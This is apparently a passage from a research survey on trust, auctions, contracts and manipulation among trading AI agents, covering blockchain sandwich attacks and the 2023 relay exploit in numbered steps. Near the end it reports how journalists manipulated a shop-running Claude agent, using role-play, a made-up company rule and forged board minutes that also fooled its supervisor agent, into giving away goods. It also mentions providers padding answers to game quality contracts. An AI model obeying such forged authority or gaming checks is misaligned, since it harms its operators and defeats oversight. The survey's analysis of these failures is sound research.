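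The sums are larger on Solana, another blockchain. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) counts 28.0 million sandwich attacks there between July 2023 and June 2026, which earned the attackers about $345 million after fees. Solana has no public queue of waiting transactions, which should have made these attacks harder.

### When a builder copies the winning bid

Searchers have to trust the builder too. Each bid arrives with the searcher's full transaction, so a builder can copy the trade, keep the profit and leave the searcher with nothing. Adadurov and colleagues, who work at the company nuconstruct, model this incentive. Let *v* be the value of an opportunity, *b* the searcher's bid and γ the share of the value that a builder could capture by copying. Copying earns the builder more than accepting the bid when γ*v* > *b*.

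Suppose that *v* is 100, γ is 0.74 and the searcher would normally bid 45, which is in line with their estimates for trades on price differences. The builder gets 45 by being honest and 74 by copying. The searcher can remove the temptation by bidding 74, which leaves it 26. Or it can bid 45 and keep 55 if the builder is honest. If the builder cheats with probability ε, the higher bid is better for the searcher when

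$$26 > 55\,(1-\varepsilon) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon > 0.53$$

A builder known to cheat at every chance would therefore receive 74 each time and never have to copy a trade. An auditor who looked only for copied trades would find none, even though searchers would be paying 29 more than they would an honest builder.

Adadurov and colleagues estimate that cheating builders could have captured another $49.4 million over the year, nearly half of what they received in payments. The estimate comes from the model, and they did not observe any builder cheating. It depends on γ, which they infer from the payments on high-value opportunities by assuming that searchers bid just enough on these to deter copying. Their totals are hard to reconcile with that assumption. For trades on price differences, the average payment was 67% of the value, but all payments together came to only 35% of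 all value, so searchers must have paid a much smaller share on the very largest opportunities. If they did so because those trades are hard to copy, the $49.4 million is too high.

### The 2023 relay attack

Another deployed mediator, a relay on Ethereum, failed in April 2023 without being dishonest. On Ethereum, a validator proposes each block, and most validators get the block's contents from a builder through software called MEV-Boost. A validator who saw the contents before committing to them could steal the trades. The relay, a third party, therefore keeps the contents secret until the validator commits to the block by signing its header, a short summary of the block.

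Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) describe how the attackers got around this:

1. They registered a validator and waited for its turn to propose a block.
2. They sent out eight large purchases as bait. Sandwich bots responded by buying the same tokens first, and a builder put all of these trades into a block.
3. They signed the block's header with two fields set to zero, which made it invalid.
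4. The relay didn't check those fields. It tried to publish the block, the network rejected it, and the relay revealed the contents to the attackers anyway.
5. They built a new block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought.

The bots paid inflated prices for tokens that they could not resell at a profit. They lost about $20 million according to Flashbots, which maintains the relay software, or $25 million according to prosecutors. The attackers' block had no rival because the relay's own block was invalid.

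Relay operators began installing a fix less than twelve hours after the attack. A relay now reveals a block's contents only after publishing the block successfully. The same day, developers found that a validator could also ask for the contents so late that it would miss its turn but still see the trades. Relay operators responded by setting a two-second deadline, then extended it to three seconds after honest validators missed their turns. Flashbots says that a relay can't distinguish an honest validator that is late from a malicious one. It also said in *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023) that the first fix had made relays slower and that the network was producing more competing blocks.

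Prosecutors charged the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno with wire fraud and money laundering offences. The jury deadlocked in November 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both on 16 November 2026. She ruled that the government had not proved a material false statement, which wire fraud requires. Placing an order in the public queue was not a promise that it would go into a block, and the false header fields had no effect on the relay because the relay never checked them. According to Protos' *Code is Law*, she described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and did not rule on whether the conduct was moral or broke other laws.

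The ruling covers one set of charges in one court, but the operator of an agent marketplace would be unwise to assume that courts will punish whatever its software fails to check. Written terms of use might help, since the judge mentioned that there were none.

### Auctions and honest auctioneers

Participants can also cheat a mediator. The users studied by Kolumbus and Nisan gained by misreporting to their own agents, and Sun and colleagues expect people to misreport to mediators for the same reason. If the traffic light let the more hurried driver go first, for example, both drivers would claim to be in a great hurry.

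Designers can respond with strategy-proof rules, under which each participant does best by being honest whatever the others do. The standard example is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does. However, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) shows that when learning agents bid in repeated second-price auctions, users can gain by misreporting their values to their own agents.

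Strategy-proof rules also give the auctioneer room to cheat. Suppose the winner must pay the second-highest bid, and the top two bids are 100 and 60. The price should be 60, but an auctioneer who has seen both bids can charge 99 by claiming somebody else bid that much, and the winner can't tell. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) cites a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer the full amount of his mailed-in bid on every lot.

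Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by cheating in a way that no single bidder could detect. They assume that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately, that the bidders' values are independent and come from the same known distribution, and that only the winner pays. Among auctions that maximise expected revenue under these conditions, none has all three properties in this table:

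| Auction | One sealed bid each | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because winners know their own bids and pay that amount. But bidders then have to guess how far below their true value to bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and the auctioneer never learns how much more that bidder would have paid. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the last rival drops out at 60. The auctioneer could invent another rival and push the price to 80, but there is only a 50% chance that the remaining bidder would pay that much, so the expected revenue is 40, less than the certain 60.

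Akbarpour and Li assume that bidders know the seller's minimum price. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, drop this assumption and find that even the first-price auction is no longer credible. In their example, two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller has no costs, so it should accept bids from 1 upwards, and the first bidder offers 5/3. The seller then falsely tells the second bidder that its costs are high and the minimum is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller goes back to the first offer, so it earns 11/6 on average, more than 5/3. Bidders who expect this trick bid less from the start, so the seller is worse off because it cannot commit. The ascending auction remains credible, and publicly announcing the minimum makes the first-price auction credible again.

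An ascending auction may burden AI agents less than it burdens people, since software can answer a long series of price calls with little computation. It is still too slow for some uses. Akbarpour and Li note that some internet advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds.

### Replacing trust with cryptography and hardware

Sometimes the drivers don't need a mediator at all. They can toss a coin between themselves with cryptographic commitments, which are codes that hide a number but let anyone check it later:

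1. Each driver secretly picks 0 or 1 and publishes a commitment to it.
2. When both commitments are public, both drivers reveal their numbers.
3. If the numbers match, A goes fast and B stops. If they differ, B goes fast and A stops. A driver who refuses to reveal a number has to stop.

Each driver averages 4.5, slightly more than the 4.33 under the original light. Neither gains by disobeying, and a driver who refuses to reveal gets 2, the same as losing the toss. There is also nobody to bribe. This works because the drivers only need a fair random draw. An auctioneer or exchange also has to handle private information, which makes it harder to replace.

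Commitments can still help there. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) describes an auction in which bidders commit to their bids and then reveal them, so the auctioneer can't make up a bid of 99 after seeing one of 100. The auctioneer could still submit fake commitments in advance and reveal only the useful ones, so anyone who doesn't reveal a bid loses money. The auction is strategy-proof and credible and takes only two rounds, provided that the auctioneer can't break the cryptography and that very high values are sufficiently rare. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later versions that work over any public broadcast channel.

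A more general tool is a cryptographic proof that a program ran as promised, which can keep the program's inputs secret. Sun and colleagues report that such proofs made neural networks the size of GPT-2 take 10 to 20 times as long to run on an ordinary processor. That figure comes from a 2022 paper and is a poor guide to the overhead today, because proof methods have had four years to improve and language models have grown much larger. But a mediator doesn't have to be a language model, and picking the second-highest of ten bids takes so few steps that even a large overhead would hardly matter. The harder problem is that a proof covers only the computation, so a mediator that throws away B's bid before it starts can still produce a valid proof for the remaining bids.

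Secure hardware avoids most of the computation that proofs require. The program runs in a sealed-off part of a processor, which signs a statement of what it ran. Participants then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that the machine's owner, who has physical access to it, can't break in. BuilderNet, a network whose members build Ethereum blocks inside such hardware, handled about 6% of the transactions in Adadurov and colleagues' data and 19% of the extracted value. This shows that secure hardware is practical for a busy mediator, although the data don't test whether it is secure. The program itself also has to be good, because the hardware would run a program that auctions sandwich positions without objection from any of its security checks.

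### Hiding the orders

A sandwich attacker needs to know what the victim is about to do. If users encrypt their orders until the sequence is final, the attacker has to guess. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example sells 100 X, expecting the user to do the same, but the user sells 100 Y instead. The attacker gets back only 81.9 X, a loss of 18.1 X. A correct guess gains 18.0 X, so guessing at random loses a little money on average, even without fees.

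However, orders may be easy to predict. Heimbach and colleagues found sandwich attacks on the Base blockchain that didn't require seeing the victims' orders, because the victims traded in regular patterns. AI agents that run on the same model and follow similar prompts could be just as predictable.

Someone also has to decrypt the orders eventually, and the relay attack worked by getting a block's contents revealed too early. In ordinary private submission, users send readable orders directly to builders or through services that promise to protect them, so they have to trust everyone who handles the orders. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 sandwiches on such orders on Ethereum over three years, probably all by a single operator. They found no builder whose blocks contained a suspicious share of the attacks, but 62.7% of the victims appeared in the records of at least one service that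 shows private orders to searchers. These services let searchers bid to trade right after a user, give the user part of the proceeds and forbid sandwiches.

Two of the services hide different details of an order, and a searcher can combine what they reveal. MEV-Share publishes hints about an order under a scrambled identifier. MEVBlocker mixes real orders with decoys and removes sensitive details from them. A searcher who sees both can scramble the identifiers from MEVBlocker in the same way and look for them on MEV-Share. A match shows that the order is real and may reveal details that neither service discloses alone. Of the victims that the researchers traced to any service, 28.3% appeared in both MEV-Share and MEVBlocker. Another service, Blink, shows complete orders to searchers it has approved, and 62.2% of the traced victims appeared there. This doesn't prove that any service was the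 source of the leak, since the same orders may have passed through other channels.

The known losses on Ethereum's private orders are modest. The attackers in Heimbach and colleagues' data kept about $255,000 after fees. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) reports higher profits, about $294,000 in just two months of 2024, and victim losses of $409,000. The studies use different rules for what counts as an attack, and such rules matter a great deal. On networks where a single operator receives all orders privately, *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found that most trades that looked like sandwiches in 2025 made small losses and were probably not attacks.

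A network can also leave transactions visible but stop the mediator from choosing their order. Tron processes transactions first come, first served, which it says prevents about 98% of front-running. Attackers still try to get their own transaction to the block producer before the victim's arrives. Heimbach and colleagues counted 38,567 successful and failed attempts, which together earned about $643,000 after fees.

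They found no persistent attackers on Arbitrum, although its design resembles Base's. They also found none on Monad, which resembles Solana but had been running for less than a year. They caution that such counts don't measure what attackers could do beyond what they do today. On Solana, the first attack they observed came more than three years after launch, so a short trial with no attacks would be weak evidence that a mediator is safe.

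### Punishing cheats afterwards

The penalty for the relay attack was too small to deter it, even with certain detection. The network automatically detected that the validator had signed two blocks for the same turn and fined it about 1 ether, then worth less than $2,000, but the gain was more than 10,000 times as large. Sigma Prime's *Unbundling attacks on MEV relays using RPC* describes another way to steal a block's contents, which also pays off if the profit exceeds a fine of about 1 ether.

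Excluding cheats may work better than fining them if they would otherwise have kept earning. In the first half of Heimbach and colleagues' data, a small group of Solana validators accounted for a disproportionate share of the sandwiches. The average number of sandwiches per day fell from about 41,000 before January 2025 to 26,000 during 2025, then to 21,000 after the last of several waves of validator delistings that October. The delistings may not explain the whole decline. Over the same period, victims became concentrated among users of particular applications, which suggests attackers had found another source of information about pending orders.

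## Contracts and who gains from them

Agents that can't trust a mediator can instead sign contracts to pay each other for cooperating. Contracts had the best average score in CoopEval, which measured the agents' combined earnings. A contract also determines how the agents divide those earnings, so each has a reason to push for a larger share.

### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, added such contracts to multi-agent reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards by trial and error. In Cleanup, one of their test games, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only while a river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave the river dirty and the apples stop growing. Gifts between agents don't help, because they leave the game's Nash equilibria unchanged. An agent also wouldn't sign a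 binding promise to clean, since it would do the work while the others ate the apples.

Christoffersen and colleagues put a negotiation before the game:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which lists payments between the agents for what each does in each situation. The payments always add up to zero.
2. Every agent accepts or vetoes the contract.
3. If all accept, the environment adds the payments to the agents' rewards for the whole game. If anyone vetoes, they play the original game.

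In Cleanup, one agent can gain by offering another a fixed amount for every square of river it cleans, because the extra apples are worth more than the payments.

Their main theorem concerns games in which every agent sees the full situation and the proposer may write any contract it likes. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of such a game gives the highest possible total reward. This is a stronger claim than the theorem behind CoopEval, which leaves universal rejection as a possible equilibrium. The proposer has to leave each of the others at least what it would get without a contract, and it keeps the rest, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. If *W*\* is the highest total and *v*ⱼ is what agent *j* gets without a contract, the proposer *i* gets

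$$V_i = W^* - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the two agents can earn at most 4 in total. The proposer only has to leave its partner the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so it keeps 3, as much as it would earn by exploiting a cooperator. Christoffersen and colleagues think this split does not matter for a fleet of robots that has to coordinate, but call it clearly unfair in other settings.

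In experiments, groups of two, four and eight agents learned to use contracts in games about traffic, pollution and shared resources. With a special training procedure, the agents' total reward came close to that of a single controller trained to act for all of them, and sometimes exceeded it.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions about the contract. Someone must be able to tell who deviated, either by seeing every action or by inferring it from what happened next. Agents may also have to be able to pay up to *R*/(1 − γ), where *R* is the largest reward in one step and γ is the weight an agent puts on the next step relative to the present one. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times the largest single reward. Agents also cannot break these contracts, because the environment changes the rewards directly.

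### Who writes the contract

A small example from Tewolde and colleagues shows how much the choice of author matters. One agent, the giver, can keep 1 for itself or give it up to create 10 for another agent, the beneficiary. Without a contract it keeps the 1. Any payment between 1 and 10 makes both better off:

| | Giver | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 1 | 0 |
| Beneficiary writes the contract and pays 1.01 | 1.01 | 8.99 |
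| Payment of 5, as in the original example | 5 | 5 |
| Giver writes the contract and charges 9.99 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

All three contracts produce a total of 10, so a test that scores only the total would rate them equally.

Writing the contract is worth almost 9 to either agent, so each would spend up to that amount to be the one who writes it. If both spend 5 on faster connections or on blocking the other's messages, they use up the whole 10 and would have been better off with no contract. Sun and colleagues expect agents to optimise for becoming the Stackelberg player, the game theory term for the one who commits first and leaves the others to respond. An agent might flood the network so that the mediator never receives its rivals' commitments. The same contest leads agents to bid for places in a block.

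Choosing the contract's author at random would remove the race, provided nobody can rig the draw. The giver's expected payoff would then be 5.50 and the beneficiary's 4.50. CoopEval's vote on proposals has a similar effect when both agents approve any contract that is better for them than having none, although one model still did worse in the Public Goods Game than it would have if everyone had defected.

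Learning agents may also not know what their actions are worth. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes work by Scheid and colleagues on two agents who learn these values as they go. Without property rights, the agents may never reach the highest total payoff, but suitable payments restore a version of the Coase theorem, the argument that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. The holder of the rights still gets paid, so an efficient outcome again does not determine how the gains are divided.

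### Promises that nobody has to accept

Agents could skip the negotiation and each post a binding promise to pay the other for cooperating. In 2005, the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that such one-sided promises need not lead to an efficient outcome. The following Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a larger temptation to defect than the earlier one, shows why:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
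|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2. An agent that defects alone gets 4 − 2.1 = 1.9, so neither wants to defect.

But A can do better by changing its promise. It still offers B 2.1 if both cooperate, but only 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects. B's promise stays as it was, so the payoffs become:

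| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.1, 1.9 |
| A defects | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

B still does best by cooperating, whatever A does. A now defects and gets 2.9, and their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3. B can do the same to A. Each agent can write a promise that earns it nearly 3, whatever fixed promise the other makes, but their combined payoff can never exceed 4, so no pair of fixed promises is stable.

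Tewolde and colleagues summarise the result as showing that one-sided payments will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but whether this holds depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the trick earns A slightly less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation. Promises of exactly 1 can then sustain cooperation, though only if agents cooperate when indifferent. Later work mostly either requires agents to accept a contract before it takes effect, which prevents A from changing its own promises without the other agent's agreement, or has them commit to payments in small steps.

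### Programs that read each other

Agents might not need payments if each could inspect how the other makes decisions. Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this in 2004 as program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. His basic example is the program described earlier, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a more flexible program. It usually runs its partner's code and copies the result, but with a small probability it cooperates without running the code. This prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that probability is 10%, a program that always defects against it gets 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 on average, while one that cooperates gets 2. The partner's code can be completely different from its own, as long as the partner cooperates.

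Both designs assume that the program responds to the true state of the world. Suppose A and B have read each other's programs, and both contain the rule "cooperate unless there is an emergency". A's owner then feeds A's program false sensor readings, or trains its emergency detector to raise false alarms. Each false alarm earns A 3 instead of 2 and leaves B with 0. Inspecting the rule would reveal nothing wrong, and A's program follows it correctly. Sun and colleagues note more generally that a credible commitment is of little help if its inputs don't reflect the true state of the world.

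B could count A's emergencies and object if there are too many, but a small excess takes a long time to detect, as with the rigged traffic light. If both programs take their readings from a shared sensor, whoever runs the sensor becomes a mediator who can take bribes. If the programs are LLM agents, the readable part may be a few lines that call a model, and nobody can tell from the model's billions of parameters how it will act. Simulating the agent helps only if it can't distinguish the simulation from the real game.

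### Paying for what can be measured

Current work on contracts often concerns a user who pays an AI service but can't see how much effort it puts in. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that current pricing creates the wrong incentives. Paying per token (the unit of text that models process) rewards the provider for long answers, while a flat subscription rewards it for cutting quality to save money. They suggest paying for results instead.

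In an experiment by Saig and colleagues, a provider can secretly answer with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The user wants GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three. Checking an answer's length is free, but judging its quality means paying for another model to write a reference answer. Under the best contract, the user pays $0.03 for long answers without further checks. The user has short answers inspected and pays $0.47 for those that compare well with the reference. The user does 14% better than under the best simpler contract, which depends only on length.

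These figures come from existing data on the three models, so no provider could respond to the contract. The calculation treats each model's chance of producing a long answer as known. A provider could tell a cheap model to pad its answers to the required 250 tokens and collect the 3 cents without inspection. Whether that is profitable depends on the costs, but using length as evidence of quality gives providers a reason to try it.

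### What a contract leaves out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it can't specify what should happen in every relevant situation. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove that incompleteness causes a loss that no realistic mechanism can eliminate, so agents also have to be prosocial.

In their model, the world can be in various states ω, and the mechanism *M* can't distinguish some of them. It must apply the same rule to all the states it can't tell apart, even if the best actions differ. The "cooperation gap" is the average difference between the highest possible total payoff and the best total that selfish agents can reach in equilibrium:

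$$\Delta(M) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[\,W^*(\omega) - \max_{a \in NE(M,\omega)} W(a,\omega)\right]$$

Here *W*(*a*, ω) is the total payoff when the agents take actions *a*, *W*\*(ω) is its highest value, and *NE*(*M*, ω) is the set of Nash equilibria under the mechanism. The theorem is that Δ(*M*) > 0 for every allowed mechanism.

However, the theorem assumes that under every allowed mechanism there is a positive probability of a state in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. In those states the best equilibrium must fall short of the best outcome, so the average gap must be positive. The assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion, so the theorem is only as useful as the reasons for believing the assumption.

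Huang and colleagues give two such reasons. The first is that working and slacking may leave the same evidence, in which case the contract has to pay the same for both and the agent still has its original reason to slack. The second is a limit on payments, which again leaves the penalty too small. Both situations are common. They acknowledge that their assumption fails when contracts are complete or when payments conditional on the right outcome have no limit.

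A contract's inability to describe the state doesn't by itself cause a loss. Suppose one of two machines is broken and the contract can't specify which, so no single instruction is right in both cases. If the contract pays the repairer a share of the day's output, the repairer will look for the broken machine and fix it. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a general version of this objection in 1999, arguing that parties who can foresee their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate don't need to describe the physical state. Other economists have disputed whether real parties can do either.

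In their preprint of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang and colleagues write "no realistic mechanism", while the abstract listed by the conference ICML has "no common mechanism". Both phrases are narrower than the claim others already cite the paper for. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* cites it as proof that no mechanism can close the gap under incomplete contracts, without mentioning the assumption.

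The proposed remedy resembles the altered rewards described earlier, in that each agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium in every state if, among other conditions, the agents can observe what they need to identify that outcome. That may be the same information that was unavailable to the contract. They also assume that λ is the same for every agent. They call prosociality "individually beneficial" because each agent earns more when all cooperate than when all defect. This doesn't give any single owner a reason to choose a prosocial agent, and they warn that one selfish agent can cause collapse.

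### The experiment with hidden effort

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues gave each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma a second choice, between high and low effort. The contract could see whether an agent cooperated but not how hard it worked. Applying their formula to the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives the following game between two agents that both cooperate:

| | B works hard | B slacks |
|---|---|---|
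| A works hard | 1.83, 1.83 | 1.58, 2 |
| A slacks | 2, 1.58 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A does better to slack if B works hard, and to work if B slacks. A contract that deters defection therefore leaves an equilibrium in which one agent works and the other slacks, for a total of 3.58. The best possible total is 3.67, and without a contract the agents end up with 1.67. The contract can recover about 96% of what the agents would otherwise lose by acting selfishly, leaving a gap of 0.09, since the theorem requires some gap to remain.

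The measured gap was much larger. The table shows how often pairs reached the best outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort, averaged over GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B:

| | Told to maximise own payoff | Neither instruction | Told to maximise the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Written agreement, not enforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
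| Contract enforced by code | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

With enforced contracts and hidden effort, selfish agents reached the best outcome about 60 percentage points less often than prosocial agents. In the version without hidden effort, the difference was 16 points, which could be due to chance. This supports the view that hidden effort limits what contracts achieve.

But the measure counts only the exact best outcome, so one slacking agent counts as a complete failure even where it reduces the pair's total payoff by only 2%. In payoffs, selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without one. Hidden effort can't explain all of this substantial loss, because cooperation reached only 82% even though open defection was observable and could be punished under the contract.

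The middle column may be the most useful result for deployment. Models that received neither instruction rarely reached the best outcome without an agreement, but did so almost 90% of the time with one, even if it was unenforced. They seem to keep agreements unless someone tells them to be selfish, as an attacker would. The right-hand column is less impressive than it looks, because choosing correctly from a small table is easy. In Yadav and colleagues' harder information-sharing task, o3 did badly despite a similar instruction.

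Huang and colleagues also had groups of agents fish from a shared pond. Going from the least to the most prosocial group raised the total catch by about 120 units, while an unenforced agreement raised it by about 30. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 units when the fish grew back at a known rate. The agents set the fishing limits too low and then renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was inefficient. A perfect contract was possible in this version of the game, so the agents drafted their contracts badly, which is a different problem from the one in the theorem.

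### Courts and deposits

Someone also has to make the parties pay what the contract requires. A court can order a company to honour its agent's contract, but only if the other side can prove what happened, and few people would sue over a payment of 1.01. Courts may be more useful as a fallback for large contracts. One design that Huang and colleagues drew on, the Ricardian contract, pairs a program with a text in ordinary language, which a court uses to settle disputes. In their experiment, another AI agent turned the agreed text into code. They did not measure how faithfully it did so, though they thought the translations seemed good.

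A deposit works faster. In the earlier example, the beneficiary could deposit the 1.01 before the giver acts. But someone has to decide whether the giver did what it agreed to do. If the beneficiary decides, it can falsely say no and take its deposit back, and if the giver decides, it can keep its 1 and claim the 1.01 too. A paid judge could take a bribe from either.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. It needs no judge when the promised action also takes place on the blockchain. If the action happens elsewhere, the program has to rely on a report, and the reporter is in the same position as a judge.

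### Contracts about contracts

Smart contracts also let agents bind themselves in ways that whoever wrote the main contract didn't foresee. Suppose the beneficiary has the sole right to propose, and would normally offer 1.01. Before it does, the giver publishes a contract under which it forfeits 10 if it accepts less than 9.90. The giver would now reject 1.01, so the beneficiary does best by paying 9.90 and keeping 0.10, which leaves its right to propose worth little.

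The beneficiary could publish its own contract first, committing to forfeit 10 if it ever pays more than 1.01. If both parties publish without seeing each other's contracts, no payment satisfies both, and they lose the entire gain of 9.

*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Daji Landis and Nikolaj Schwartzbach, 2023) compares two smart contracts for online trade that serve the same purpose and finds that only one stays secure when the parties can sign side contracts. It also describes an attack on first-price auctions for space in a block. The attacker uses a side contract to get their own transaction included at almost no cost and to push most other bidders into a lottery for the remaining space. The users gain, and the block producers lose their revenue. An analysis of the auction alone would not find this attack, so a test of any contract mechanism should let the agents write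 side contracts.

### Flaws in the code

A smart contract runs its code as written, including any mistakes. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. Most of the Ethereum community agreed to rewrite the blockchain's records to return the money, a remedy that a small marketplace could not expect. In 2017, a user froze more than 500,000 ether, apparently by accident, by destroying code that many wallets made by the company Parity relied on.

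AI agents can now look for such flaws themselves. In December 2025, Anthropic published a study in which agents attacked simulated copies of real smart contracts. On contracts that criminals had exploited after the models' training data ended, the agents' attacks would have stolen $4.6 million. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They found two new flaws, worth $3,694, and the search cost $3,476 with GPT-5. The profit was small, but both models are now well behind the best available, and a better or cheaper model needs to find only a little more to make the search worthwhile.

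Exploitable flaws are a particular danger in contracts that agents write for a single deal, since nobody is likely to audit them. Publishing the code lets an honest partner check it, but also lets an attacker search it for flaws. A marketplace can reduce the damage by limiting how much money each contract may hold, but the limit would also cap the penalty for breaking the contract.

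## What agents do in markets: unequal bargains, manipulation and collusion

In most trials of AI agents as traders, two agents exchange messages in ordinary language until they agree on a price or give up, with no mediators or custom contracts. The user's outcome then depends on how well their agent bargains, whether anyone tries to fool it, and whether the sellers collude against their customers.

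### Stronger and weaker models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the trial closest to a real market between agents. It involved real people, goods and money, but nobody was attacking the market. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The company later gave each employee a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned from sales and minus what they had spent. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack without human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

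Anthropic secretly varied the models by running four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest. Only the deals from one all-Opus version took effect, so the evidence on unequal agents comes from deals that nobody carried out.

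For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The price would therefore be about $5 higher with an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer than the other way around, which is a quarter of the average price of $20. One broken bike, sold between the same two people, went for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Anthropic notes that Opus agents may also have found better opportunities, so bargaining skill may not explain all of the difference. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices or its chance of selling, so users apparently couldn't make up for a weak model with tougher instructions.

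Users of Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice a disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from the four versions. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With only 28 people, this split is consistent with both no preference and a strong preference for Opus, so the rankings are weaker evidence than the fairness ratings.

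As with contracts, the number of completed deals doesn't measure who got most of the gains. Project Deal also can't show how agents cope with fraud. The traders were colleagues who would soon meet in person, so they had little reason to cheat each other over items such as a used snowboard. Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Only agents could talk to agents, so no person could keep trying messages until one made an agent give its goods away.

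### An agent whose customers want free goods

A few weeks earlier, nearly 70 customers, including journalists at The Wall Street Journal, had tried to outwit an AI agent that ran a small shop in the newspaper's newsroom. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, set up the shop in mid-November 2025. They had already let Claude run a similar one in Anthropic's office for *Project Vend* (2025). The newsroom agent, named Claudius, ordered the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, with instructions to make a profit. The money, goods and people were again real. Joanna Stern describes the result in an article that To Vima republished.

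Claudius first ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was strict while only a handful of people could talk to it. After the channel opened to the whole group, one reporter used more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

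Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius. This worked until the reporter came back with forged documents, including board minutes that suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, which accepted the suspension after some discussion, and everything was free again.

The supervisor did not help because it had no independent way to check the documents. A marketplace that adds more agents to approve a deal has the same problem if they all read the same forged evidence. Ordinary software that allowed only a named person to change prices would have stopped this particular attack.

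Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its conversation history grew. An Anthropic manager added that this version of the model had fewer guardrails than those the public uses. Both are reasons to expect a newer commercial agent to do better. However, these attackers were amateurs trying to get snacks, and a professional thief would have had more to gain.

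### False claims and first offers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested manipulation in a fully simulated market built by Microsoft. Agents for up to 100 customers searched among up to 300 businesses, asked about prices and amenities, and paid for an order. An order was worth twice the average price of its items to the customer, or nothing if it missed any requirement. For example, paying $11 for a dish with an average price of $11 left the customer $11 better off if the restaurant met every requirement, but $11 worse off if it lacked the requested outdoor seating.

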